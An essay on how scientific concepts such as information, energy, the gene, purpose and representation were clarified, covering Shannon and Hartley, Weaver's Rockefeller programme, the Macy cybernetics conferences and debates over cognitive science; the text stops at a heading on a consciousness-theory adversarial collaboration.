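The modern concept of information came from engineers who wanted to send more telegraph and telephone messages along the same wires, as *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951) recounts. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, engineers in the Bell telephone company's research organisation, did much of the early work. *Claude E. Shannon and Information Theory* (2018) credits them with making Claude Shannon's 1948 paper possible.

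In 1924 Nyquist worked out how the speed of a telegraph depends on the number of different currents it can send. Hartley wanted a general measure for comparing communication systems, and in 1928 he proposed using the logarithm of the number of possible messages. If a sender chooses n symbols in a row from an alphabet of s symbols, she can send sⁿ different messages, so the measure is

H = n log s

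Because Hartley's measure is logarithmic, a message of twenty letters contains twice as much information as a message of ten. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A report of ten coin tosses has 1,024 possible versions, so it contains 10 bits. Hartley ignored whether anybody understood the message, because understanding makes no difference to what a cable can transmit.

Hartley's measure treats every message as equally likely. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 90% of the time. Each has two possible results, so Hartley's measure gives 1 bit per toss for both. But somebody who expects the second coin to land heads will usually be right, so she learns less from seeing it land. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs who had also trained as an engineer, took the probabilities into account:

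H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible results, and p is the probability of each. For the fair coin, the measure is

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit

and for the biased coin it is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The second number has a practical meaning. Suppose someone wants to report 1,000 tosses of the biased coin using only the digits 0 and 1. If she uses one digit per toss, she needs 1,000 digits. But she could instead take the tosses in pairs, and send 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. The average length is then

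0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29

digits per pair, or about 645 digits for all 1,000 tosses. The best code for groups of three needs about 533. Shannon proved that longer groups can bring the average as close as she likes to about 469 digits, but that no code without errors can bring it lower. The same quantity helped him work out how fast people can send messages through a noisy line with almost no mistakes. In Carnap's terms, the new concept was fruitful as well as exact.

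Shannon got these results by separating the amount of information from its meaning. In his introduction to Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), Warren Weaver described information as a measure of the sender's freedom of choice. If the only two possible messages are the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", and they are equally likely, choosing between them involves one bit. Weaver stressed that this amount belongs to the whole situation, not to either message.

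The measure therefore doesn't show how much anyone learns from a book. A page of random letters contains log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per letter, more than a page of ordinary English, though a reader learns less from it. Shannon later estimated that English contains about one bit per letter, because readers can often guess what comes next.

Researchers in many fields soon adopted the new vocabulary, including some who hoped to explain purpose by information and feedback. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, complained that information theory had become more fashionable than its accomplishments justified. He warned that its main results had a very specific aim that might not be relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". For example, mathematics alone cannot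 show that people sometimes interpret signals as an ideal decoder would, so researchers have to test this in a wide range of situations. He also criticised his own field, asking for a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

The wider concept of information remains disputed. In *The Historiographic Conceptualization of Information*, Geoghegan (2008) reports that scientists have given very different accounts of where information theory came from and what it covers. Strawson would have expected much the same, because Shannon's definition replaced the everyday idea of information for one purpose and left other questions about it unanswered.

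Hartley and Shannon also worked deliberately, but they were looking for a measure of information, which is a narrower goal than working out what information is. They needed to compare cables and codes, and could check whether their measure helped them do so. The work combined mathematics with engineering, and one company employed people who knew both.

### Energy

No institution or group of researchers set out to clarify the concept of energy. In 1959 Kuhn asked why so many of the ideas behind energy conservation came to "lie so close to the surface of scientific consciousness" between 1830 and 1850. He counted twelve pioneers, including engineers, physicians and physicists, who had each grasped part of the principle that energy can change form but is never created or destroyed.

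Robert Mayer was a ship's doctor on a voyage to the Dutch East Indies in 1840. *Robert Mayer and the Conservation of Energy* (Caneva, 1993) reports that he noticed the blood from a sailor's veins was lighter in color than he expected. Mayer thought the body needs to burn less food to keep warm in a hot climate, which leaves more oxygen in the blood. This led him to ask how the food we burn relates to the heat and work we produce.

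James Joule, a brewer's son from Manchester, was building electric motors and wanted to know how much work he could get from the zinc in their batteries. This led him to study the relationship between work and heat. In one experiment, falling weights warmed a container of water by turning a paddle in it. His 1845 result was that the work done by 890 pounds falling one foot would warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit (Bowler and Morus 2020, *The Conservation of Energy*). The modern figure is about 778 pounds. Joule suggested that people test his theory at waterfalls. On his figure, water that falls 160 feet at Niagara should be 160/890 ≈ 0.18 degrees warmer at the bottom.

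Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, explains that the Danish engineer Ludvig Colding believed nobody could create or destroy the forces of nature because they expressed God's essence. When he took the idea to the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted in 1840, Ørsted told him to do experiments on friction before announcing it. Colding found that the heat produced by friction was proportional to the work done.

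One difficulty was that scientists used the word "force" for both what we now call force and what we now call energy. A nail can exert a force on a picture for a hundred years without transferring any energy. A falling weight also exerts a force, but it transfers energy and can warm water, and someone has to lift it again before it can do so a second time. Scientists could not clearly state that total energy stays constant while they used the same word for force and energy.

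Kuhn thought the idea of energy conservation appeared when it did for three reasons: scientists were discovering many ways to turn one natural power into another, they were interested in engines, and some of them held a German philosophy that regarded nature as a unity. *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) reports that historians have since rejected the first and third explanations. Physicists already knew of many such conversions in the late eighteenth century, and closer study found no important contributor with a connection to the German philosophy. The interest in engines clearly mattered to Joule, but Kragh found that it played no part in Colding's early work.

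Also, the pioneers probably did not all discover the same thing. The French engineer Sadi Carnot, who is on Kuhn's list, argued in 1824 that heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, much as water does work by falling, and that no heat is used up. Joule later argued that engines turn heat into work. Colding believed that thinking used up the forces of nature, so their total was continually falling. Bowler and Morus question whether we can even "discover" a theoretical generalisation the way we discover a planet.

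What the case shows about planning depends on how independent the pioneers were. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that repeated discoveries suggest a discovery becomes somewhat inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. If twelve people each came to energy conservation on their own, a planned programme would probably have brought the discovery forward by only a few years. But *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands the list to twenty pioneers and finds that virtually all of them were in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, so they count as fewer than twenty separate discoveries.

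Katzir shows that scientists also made good use of the idea of energy before anyone had defined it. Alessandro Volta thought that contact between different metals was enough to produce a battery's current. Peter Mark Roget, and later Michael Faraday, objected that contact uses nothing up, so such a battery could produce work forever. They correctly concluded that chemical changes must supply the current, although neither had a clear concept of energy. This fits Wyeth's advice to work on particular problems better than Benson-Tilsen's plan to prepare all the relevant concepts first.

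Energy is therefore a good example for Polanyi's view that scientists should choose their own steps. Mayer, Joule and Colding each worked deliberately on a question of their own, but nobody brought them together to clarify a concept. The result was exact enough for physicists to calculate with, yet some still find it puzzling. Bevilacqua, in *History and Meaning of the Principle of Energy Conservation*, contrasts Kuhn's confident statement that energy is conserved with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, a few years later, that "we do not understand energy conservation".

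### The gene

In biology, the Rockefeller Foundation did organise people and money on a large scale. In 1932 it put Warren Weaver, the mathematician who later explained Shannon's work, in charge of its natural sciences division. He believed that the future of physical science lay in applying it to biology.

Weaver's plan was unusual, as Kohler explains in *The Management of Science*. The foundation's trustees feared seeming to dictate the course of research. In the 1920s, the Rockefeller charities had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments. One of them spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6% went directly to research. Weaver instead chose projects according to an elaborate plan, helped formulate research schemes and looked for scientists to carry them out. Kohler calls him a "manager of science", though he didn't supervise the work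 in detail.

Weaver's programme ran from 1933 to 1951 and paid for physical and chemical techniques such as X-ray crystallography, radioactive tracers and very fast centrifuges. He first called its subject "vital essences", and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology". He wanted to make biology more like physics and chemistry, and didn't set out to clarify the concept of the gene. But the Rockefeller Archive Center lists George Beadle and Edward Tatum among the scientists he supported, and their work changed that concept.

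When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he chose not to say what a gene was made of. Biologists inferred genes from how traits appeared in successive generations, and they soon worked out where many genes lay along the chromosomes, but this didn't show what a gene does. Beadle, a geneticist, and Tatum, a biochemist, used X-rays to damage the genes of a bread mould that normally makes nearly all its own vitamins. They raised each strain on rich food and then tested whether it could live on a plain diet. The 299th strain grew only if they added vitamin B6, and breeding experiments showed that it had inherited the defect through a single gene. In 1941 they concluded that genes control particular chemical reactions in the cell.

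In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues found evidence that genes are made of DNA, and in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure, with help from Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs. Biologists could then describe a gene as a stretch of DNA that tells the cell how to make a protein.

People disagree about how much of this was due to Weaver. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, a forum post, endorses the view that he "basically created" molecular biology by funding it so early. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which is not a neutral source, credits the foundation with creating the conditions for the field. The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged such accounts in 1982, arguing that the foundation overrated what biology could gain from the techniques of physics. Lily Kay later gave the foundation a central role, but thought its hopes of controlling human behaviour had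 influenced which science it funded.

Some of the important work happened outside Weaver's programme. Avery, for example, was at the Rockefeller Institute, which had its own laboratories and directors. Prominent physicists such as Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger were also turning to biology, according to an online overview by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Grants for equipment and salaries probably sped up the research, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what the scientists would have done otherwise.

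Weaver also couldn't know which combinations of fields would succeed. According to the EPFL overview, it was not at all clear in the 1930s and 1940s whether any of them would, and the candidates included colloid chemistry and radiation biology as well as crystallography. He funded many kinds of work, a sensible plan given this uncertainty. The National Library of Medicine also describes a letter in which he doubted that the reductionism of modern physics was suitable for studying biology.

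The concept of the gene later split into three. Geneticists had used the word for the smallest part of a chromosome that can mutate, the smallest part that can be exchanged with another chromosome, and the part that performs a single function. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer, who had trained as a physicist, mapped a small region of a virus's DNA in enough detail to separate these meanings. A mutation can change a single letter of DNA, and an exchange can separate two adjacent letters, but a unit of function is usually hundreds or thousands of letters long. As with the two tests for the size of a collection, people had not needed to choose between the meanings until they studied cases where the choice made a difference.

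Describing a gene as the instructions for one protein also turned out to be too simple. In 1977 biologists discovered that the instructions for a protein often lie in separate pieces, which cells can sometimes join in different ways. In one gene that helps fruit flies wire their nervous systems, four of the pieces come in 12, 48, 33 and 2 versions. A cell uses one version of each, so the gene can produce 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 different proteins.

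The "gene for" a trait also may not be a gene in the molecular sense. The most common genetic cause of blue eyes in Europeans is a change in a single letter of DNA. The letter is in a gene called HERC2, but the change affects eye colour by reducing the activity of a neighbouring gene, OCA2. A doctor can call this letter the "gene for blue eyes" when predicting the colour of a baby's eyes, but a biochemist studying how the pigment is made needs to distinguish between the letter, HERC2 and OCA2. Biologists now have several useful concepts of the gene instead of one, and the same could happen with agency.

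### The attempts nobody remembers

These four cases show that people can clarify basic concepts with or without a plan. But like the innovations in Project Hindsight and TRACES, they are all successes, so we can't tell from them how often either approach works. If Hilbert's problem had produced only confusion, few people would discuss it today as an example of how to choose a research goal.

Leibniz was at least as ambitious as Hilbert. He hoped for a method of settling disputes in metaphysics, physics and ethics by calculation, and two years before his death he wrote that he would still hope to develop it if he were younger or had talented young men to help him. He made little progress, but Hilbert's group regarded him as the originator of their approach. A historian could therefore count his project as a failure or as an early part of a success that took more than two centuries.

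The Rockefeller Foundation also had plans that came to little. In the mid-1920s Edwin Embree started a programme in "human biology", which covered human genetics, brain research and the supposed biology of race. The foundation abandoned it after a reorganisation in 1928. A history of molecular biology that begins with Weaver will leave out Embree's programme, even though the same foundation planned both his and Weaver's.

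Failures of undirected research are even easier to miss. An engineer in 1840 whose idea about force led nowhere may never have published it, and no programme would have recorded it. The missing cases could therefore make either approach look better than it was.

Historians could reduce this problem by starting from lists people wrote before they knew how things would turn out. Hilbert's 23 problems are one such list. Another would be every project Weaver considered in 1933, including those he rejected. Historians could trace what became of each project, and biologists who weren't told which ones he had funded could judge whether it had clarified a concept. Even if the funded projects did better, Weaver might just have been good at recognising work that would have succeeded anyway. The most informative comparison would be between projects he only just accepted and those he only just turned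 down.

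## Cybernetics and cognitive science as planned sciences of mind

Weaver paid for research on living things without asking anyone to settle what a gene is. The founders of cybernetics in the 1940s and of cognitive science in the 1970s were more ambitious, because they brought together people from many disciplines to study the mind itself. American foundations paid for both efforts. A movement like this can clarify a concept without becoming a discipline, or the reverse, so it makes sense to check for each result separately.

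### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to help gunners hit aircraft. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, explains that the device had to predict from tracking data where a plane would be when a shell arrived. If the shell takes 20 seconds and the plane flies at 100 metres per second, the gunner must aim two kilometres ahead. Weaver's wartime office paid for the work. The device never went into service, but it led Wiener and Bigelow to write a short paper about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. According to Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics".

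Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose. If a bird builds a nest in order to raise chicks, the chicks seem to be a cause of the nest, although they don't exist yet. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, avoided this problem by calling behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. In the most important kind of purposeful behaviour, the system corrects itself according to the difference between its present state and that final condition. This difference exists now, so the final condition doesn't have to cause the behaviour from the future.

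Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback. Suppose that a motorised gun points 16 degrees to the left of a stationary target, and that once a second the motor removes half of the remaining error. The error falls from 16 degrees to 8, 4, 2 and 1. In general, if the motor corrects a fraction *k* of an error *e*, the next error is

(1 − *k*) × *e*

If *k* is 1.5, the gun swings past the target each time, but the errors still shrink: 16, −8, 4, −2. If *k* is 2.5, they grow: 16, −24, 36, −54. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed a similar problem in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful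 movement. Neuroscientists still think that it helps people correct their movements, though many now emphasize prediction more than feedback.

Feedback alone also has trouble with moving targets. If the target moves 3 degrees a second and the motor removes half the error each second, the gun ends up 6 degrees behind, because at that point the target's motion adds 3 degrees of error a second and the motor removes 3. To do better, the system has to predict where the target will be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a running animal has to predict two paths, the animal's and the stone's.

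These distinctions apply to machines as well as animals. A clock runs in an orderly way but works towards no final condition, so it isn't purposeful. An ordinary gun isn't purposeful either, because someone can fire it at random. A thermostat and a target-seeking torpedo are purposeful. An early account, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, describes the problem in both organisms and machines as one of signals travelling around closed paths, in which the energy involved didn't matter. A physiologist and an engineer could therefore use the same concept for very different materials.

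### Goals that do not exist

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that a system can reach a goal only if it gets "signals from the goal" at some time. They allowed that the signals might come before the action, as when a snake sees a frog and then strikes too fast to correct its aim. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people often pursue things that don't exist. Someone can drill for oil where there isn't any, so no signal can come from the oil.

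The obvious repair is to put the goal inside the system. If a thermostat is set to 25 degrees in a house that the heater can only warm to 18, no signal can come from a part of the house at 25 degrees, because there isn't one. The thermostat compares a signal from the room with its own setting. In 1973 the control theorist William Powers developed a theory of behaviour based on this idea, in which organisms act to bring their perceptions closer to internal reference values. But for the woman drilling for oil, we would have to explain what makes some state of her brain a setting for oil rather than for any black liquid. The repair therefore replaces one foundational question with another, that of how brain states come to be about things.

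In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised a second objection, that feedback may fit several goals equally well. In 1943 Allied ships began towing noisemakers as protection against German torpedoes that homed in on propeller sounds. A torpedo that followed a noisemaker could be described as seeking a ship and failing, or as seeking a noise and succeeding. An experiment can show that the torpedo follows noise, but to say that it failed we also have to consider its designers' purpose, which was to hit ships. The thermostat next to the lamp raised the same difficulty.

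Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). Taylor answered that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. This is awkward for the original paper, which took the concept of purpose from our awareness of voluntary action but defined it by what an observer can see. Taylor also pointed out that the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis in 1917. If Taylor was right, the original paper's engineering was more novel than its definition of purpose.

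That engineering was still useful, because someone who knows how *k* affects the gun can predict when it will swing out of control and look for the same pattern in a patient. In Carnap's terms, the new concept was exact and fruitful but not very similar to the old one, since it left out what makes a goal belong to a system.

### Ten meetings in seven years

Wiener later wrote that he and Rosenblueth saw their paper as only a programme for a large body of experiments. They hoped to found an interdisciplinary institute centred on this topic. Instead, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, paid for a series of meetings between 1946 and 1953. Mead recalled that at an earlier Macy meeting, in 1942, Rosenblueth's ideas excited her so much that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth until the meeting was over.

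Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the nervous system, chaired the ten conferences. The members, about twenty at a time, included the mathematicians Wiener, John von Neumann and Walter Pitts, the anthropologists Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), published during the series, named the subject and defined it in the subtitle as "control and communication in the animal and the machine".

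Some of the arguments at the conferences were about concepts. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts had described nerve cells as on-off switches. At the 1950 conference the physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that gradual chemical and electrical changes might matter just as much, and the members argued about whether the brain is digital or analogue. Bateson complained that they were confusing the distinction between digital and analogue with the one between discontinuous and continuous. For example, a clock hand that jumps once a second is discontinuous but still analogue, because its position stands for the time.

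Two years later the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described his "homeostat", a machine made of four connected units, each built to keep a needle near the centre. When a needle strays too far, a switch changes that unit's connections at random, and the switching continues until the whole machine is stable. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 arrangements. Ashby thought the machine adapted much as a brain does, but Bigelow doubted that finding a stable arrangement by chance should count as learning. The scientists also argued with Kubie about whether anyone could measure the unconscious processes that psychoanalysts described.

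In a letter to Wiener in November 1946, von Neumann complained that they had picked about the most complicated object there is, the human brain, and suggested studying viruses instead. Max Delbrück, a physicist whose work on viruses that infect bacteria helped to found molecular biology, came to one conference and found it vacuous. Von Neumann seems to have been right that viruses were easier, since molecular biologists soon worked out how genes function, but they haven't explained what a purpose is.

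At the last conference McCulloch tried to list what the members had agreed on. He found little except that they had got to know one another and learned to argue fairly. By then Wiener and von Neumann had stopped attending, and Wiener had broken off relations with McCulloch and Pitts. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues held a workshop on what he had named "artificial intelligence". McCarthy later wrote that he chose the name partly to avoid cybernetics, so that he would not have to follow Wiener or argue with him.

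The lack of a permanent institution may have hurt cybernetics more than quarrels did. The conference members met for a couple of days once or twice a year, then returned to departments that hired, taught and promoted people by the standards of their own fields. They could also use its ideas without leaving those fields. An ecologist, for example, could look for feedback between predators and prey without becoming a cyberneticist. Cybernetics outlasted the conferences. Pickering dates its best years from the late 1940s into the 1960s and says it has kept changing since. In the United States, however, it never became a discipline that most universities taught.

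### The Sloan Foundation's hexagon

In 1978 a committee reported to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation on the new field of cognitive science, and cybernetics had a small place in its plan. Its report included a diagram of a hexagon with psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology at the corners, and lines between the disciplines that already worked together. The psychologist George Miller, who helped write the report, later explained that the line between computer science and neuroscience, one of fifteen possible pairs, stood for cybernetics.

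The report said that a shared aim had created the field: "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realises them. According to Howard Gardner's history, *The Mind's New Science* (1985), the foundation first committed up to $15 million to the field and later raised this to $20 million. Unlike the Macy conferences, cognitive science gained lasting institutions. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977. Three of its founders, Allan Collins and Donald Norman from psychology and Roger Schank from artificial intelligence, set up the Cognitive Science Society two years later. Some universities began awarding degrees in the subject.

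In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues asked in *What happened to cognitive science?* whether all this had produced a discipline. They used four indicators: the departments where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, the journals that it cited or that cited it, the courses that cognitive science students took at university, and the subjects their teachers had trained in.

*Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science* (Coltheart, 2023) quotes many of Núñez and colleagues' figures. More than half of the journal's author affiliations were in psychology, 8.5% in computer science, 7% in neuroscience, 3% in philosophy and 1% in anthropology. After 2000, fewer than 10% were in cognitive science departments or programmes. The number of journals in its citation network fell by 23% between 2000 and 2014, and none of them were in philosophy or anthropology. *The Value of Diversity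 in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) adds that the university data included no teachers with a background in anthropology and no compulsory anthropology courses. Núñez and colleagues concluded that the programme had failed to become "a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field".

Bender, who works on both psychology and anthropology, points out that the university data suggest the field lacks coherence, while the journal data suggest it lacks diversity. Fixing either problem could make the other worse. If psychologists took over entirely and taught every student the same course, cognitive science would be more coherent but less diverse.

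### Whether unity was ever the plan

Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, replied that many early researchers never intended to create a single integrated field. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked two of the founders about this. Norman answered that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition. Collins said he hadn't thought about it. He and the others had noticed that people in artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were working on related issues, and they wanted a journal for the theoretical links between them.

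Founders' memories after forty years are weak evidence of what they intended, especially since Gentner sent them the critical article along with her question. The journal's subtitle, which has been "A Multidisciplinary Journal" since it began, is better evidence. But the founders' intentions matter only for deciding whether their plan failed. Whatever they intended, this kind of organisation has not so far produced a unified science of mind.

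Gentner thinks cognitive science shouldn't become a single discipline. She compares cognitive scientists to speakers of six languages who meet to solve a common problem. They won't invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others, and occasionally a pair will find an area where they can make rapid progress. She worries about psychology's dominance, though, and wants reviewers to stop demanding experiments with human subjects in every paper. Bender also defends variety. A study of how people count on their fingers, for instance, has to consider mental representation, the body and tools that a culture passes on.

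Núñez and colleagues had also complained that cognitive science never became a successful "research programme", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a series of theories built around a core that researchers protect from refutation. Cooper considers this the wrong standard for a whole discipline. Norman likewise said that no discipline, including physics, has a single coherent view. Psychology might not meet the standard either. LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?* describes how the psychologist Sigmund Koch wanted to rename his subject "the psychological studies" because he thought it could never be a coherent discipline.

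These replies work better against the demand for a single theory than against the evidence about teaching. Physicists may disagree about what lies behind quantum mechanics, but nearly all physics students learn mechanics, electromagnetism and how to solve the same kinds of problems. In their rejoinder, *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* (2020), Núñez and colleagues stressed that institutions awarding degrees in cognitive science have no consistent curriculum, and repeated that the field has no coherent conceptual core. They agreed that it began as a set of disciplines working side by side and said that it had stayed that way. Both sides therefore accept much the same history and disagree mainly about whether that history is a failure.

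Other critics rejected the whole assessment. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, said the criteria didn't reflect the true nature of a field thriving in research and education. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, thought it was too early to argue that cognitive science was over.

### How much of it is psychology

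Such indicators can easily mislead, as the count of anthropologists shows. The journal had more than fifty affiliations in psychology for every one in anthropology. Few anthropologists study cognition, and Bender estimates that psychology has between ten and a hundred times as many potential contributors. If so, fifty to one is about what we should expect. Anthropology looks badly underrepresented when that ratio is compared with total membership of the main American associations, which is about twelve to one (118,000 psychologists and 10,000 anthropologists).

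Citation counts can also mislead. In 2008 *Cognitive Science* published a study of how people in rural Madagascar think about death and ancestors. More than half of its 51 references were to work in anthropology, but only two were to articles in anthropology journals, because anthropologists prefer to publish books. Counting only citations to anthropology journals would have missed nearly all of this influence.

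Bender also looked at the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which had published 495 papers in its first ten years. Of these, 442 belonged to 42 collections on particular topics. She searched the titles and keywords of these 442 papers for terms such as "ethno" and "cultur", and found that 55 (12%) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. Thirteen of the collections included such work.

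This shows that anthropology was present, but it is weak evidence that the field as a whole is diverse. The journal's editors look for work outside the mainstream, so it reflects what they invite as well as what cognitive scientists normally do. The search would also count papers about whether anthropology belongs in cognitive science or why anthropologists are missing from it. Such papers may make up part of the 12%, since the collection with the most contributions was about anthropology's role in the field.

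Even psychology's share depends on how it is counted. When researchers submit a paper to *Cognitive Science*, they may choose one or more fields that describe it. In Cooper's analysis, which Gentner reports, psychology's share fell slightly, from 78% of submissions in 2002–2006 to 71% in 2015–2019, while artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25% to 12%. Coltheart gives only 46% for psychology in 2021. Most of the difference arises because his figure is a share of the fields chosen, not of the papers. He reports 537 choices for 393 papers, of which 45.6%, or about 245, were psychology. That is about 62% of the papers, or 73% if we leave out the roughly 15% for which no field was chosen.

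Coltheart thought the only reliable method was to read the papers, so he read all 131 that the journal published in 2021. He judged that 77 of them (59%) drew on at least two disciplines. Of these, 38 used linguistics, 26 artificial intelligence, 18 philosophy, 8 neuroscience and 6 anthropology. All 131 used cognitive psychology. He concludes that psychology is the hub of the field and the other disciplines are its spokes. He admits that his judgements were partly subjective, and he argues that work isn't cognitive science unless it involves cognitive psychology. A researcher who disagrees would also look for cognitive science elsewhere.

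*Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) compared papers published from 2012 to 2022 in two leading cognitive science journals with those in the journal *Psychological Science*, a comparison that earlier studies had lacked. In the cognitive science journals, 57% of first authors came from psychology departments, compared with 59% in *Psychological Science*. Eight of the ten most common keywords were the same in both fields' journals. The other two were "computational modelling" and "language acquisition" in cognitive science, and "motivation" and "learning" in psychology. On this evidence, the two groups mostly study the same things, but cognitive scientists build more formal models.

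Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, analysed the words in papers rather than their authors' departments, and its result was more encouraging. It measured how similar cognitive science texts are to those of other fields, and found a balanced engagement with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. The two results are compatible, because a study of departments counts a psychologist who writes about grammar as a psychologist, even if her paper reads like linguistics. Psychologists may therefore have absorbed ideas from the other disciplines while replacing the people who brought them.

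*Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (Leydesdorff and Goldstone, 2014) analyzes three decades of references in the journal *Cognitive Science*. It describes an interdisciplinary space that researchers built in the 1980s and developed in the 1990s, before the journal moved back into cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

Some of the missing researchers may have gone elsewhere. *The demise of cognitive science*, a post on the blog Philosophy of Brains, argues that cognitive neuroscience is gradually replacing the old alliance between psychology and artificial intelligence. A count of authors in one journal would probably miss this change, since neuroscientists have their own journals.

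### What happened to the concepts

None of these counts shows whether cognitive scientists made any concept clearer. Their argument about representation is probably the best evidence that they did. The field's founders assumed that the mind works on symbols, much as a computer program does. In the 1980s "connectionists" built networks of simple units that store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned to give "walked" for "walk" and "went" for "go", although nobody had given it a rule about adding "-ed".

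Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn answered in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. A network might learn one without the other. The argument separated two meanings of "representation", and researchers can now say which one they mean. In the first, something inside a system carries information that guides its behaviour, as the connections in the verb network do. In the second, it also has parts that recombine to make new thoughts. Researchers still disagree about how far minds need the second kind.

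Gentner describes the fight as fierce, with scathing dismissals on both sides, and says it left the field with a broader idea of what a representation could be. She thinks this would not have happened if cognitive science had settled on a fixed framework early. That is plausible, since a journal committed to symbols might have rejected the connectionists' papers. But the connectionists also published books and had allies in other fields, so they might have made their case without the journal.

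The larger change, from studying only behaviour to studying the mind, came too early for the Sloan Foundation's programme to have caused it. Abburu and Mukherjee cite a citation analysis by Engelen and colleagues, which found that researchers who studied mental processes were already a sizeable group within psychology in the 1960s and had largely displaced behaviourism by the late 1970s. The foundation's money helped to build a field after most of this change had happened.

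Organisation on a smaller scale also contributed to that earlier change. In 1960 Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner founded a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard, where young psychologists could discuss the mind with people such as the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The centre didn't try to merge their disciplines or require anyone to agree on what a mind is before joining.

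## Testing theories of consciousness by adversarial collaboration

Members of the Harvard centre could disagree about the mind for years without having to test one another's views. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side's view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies, in which hardly anyone concedes anything.

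Consciousness research looked like a good place to try adversarial collaboration. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that researchers still take more than 20 theories seriously. Supporters of each theory had mostly tested it separately from the others, and which theory a study supports often depends on its methods. For example, if volunteers press a button whenever they see a word, their brain activity will reflect deciding and pressing as well as seeing. The front of the brain may then look more important to consciousness than it is.

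### Two theories

According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, people are conscious of whatever information their brain makes widely available. Suppose someone flashes the word "lion" for a thirtieth of a second and then covers it with a pattern. The viewer's visual areas may process the word even though she reports seeing nothing. If the word stays up longer, it can suddenly set off strong activity across a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Proponents call this burst "ignition". This activity makes the word available to many parts of the brain at once, so she can say it, remember it or act on it.

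Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, starts from claims about experience that its proponents treat as self-evident, such as that every experience is unified. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, which The Conversation describes as roughly the information a whole system has over and above its parts. Suppose two lamps update once a second. If each lamp keeps its own state, we can infer what each was doing a second ago from its current state (one bit per lamp), and looking at both together adds nothing. If each lamp copies the other instead, we can't infer a lamp's past from its own current state, but we can infer what both were doing by looking at the pair, which gives two bits. On a simple early version of the measure, the first pair has 2 − 2 = 0 bits of integrated information and the second has 2 − 0 = 2. The current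 version uses a more complicated quantity called phi, and also implies that some very simple systems are slightly conscious.

### What the rivals agreed in advance

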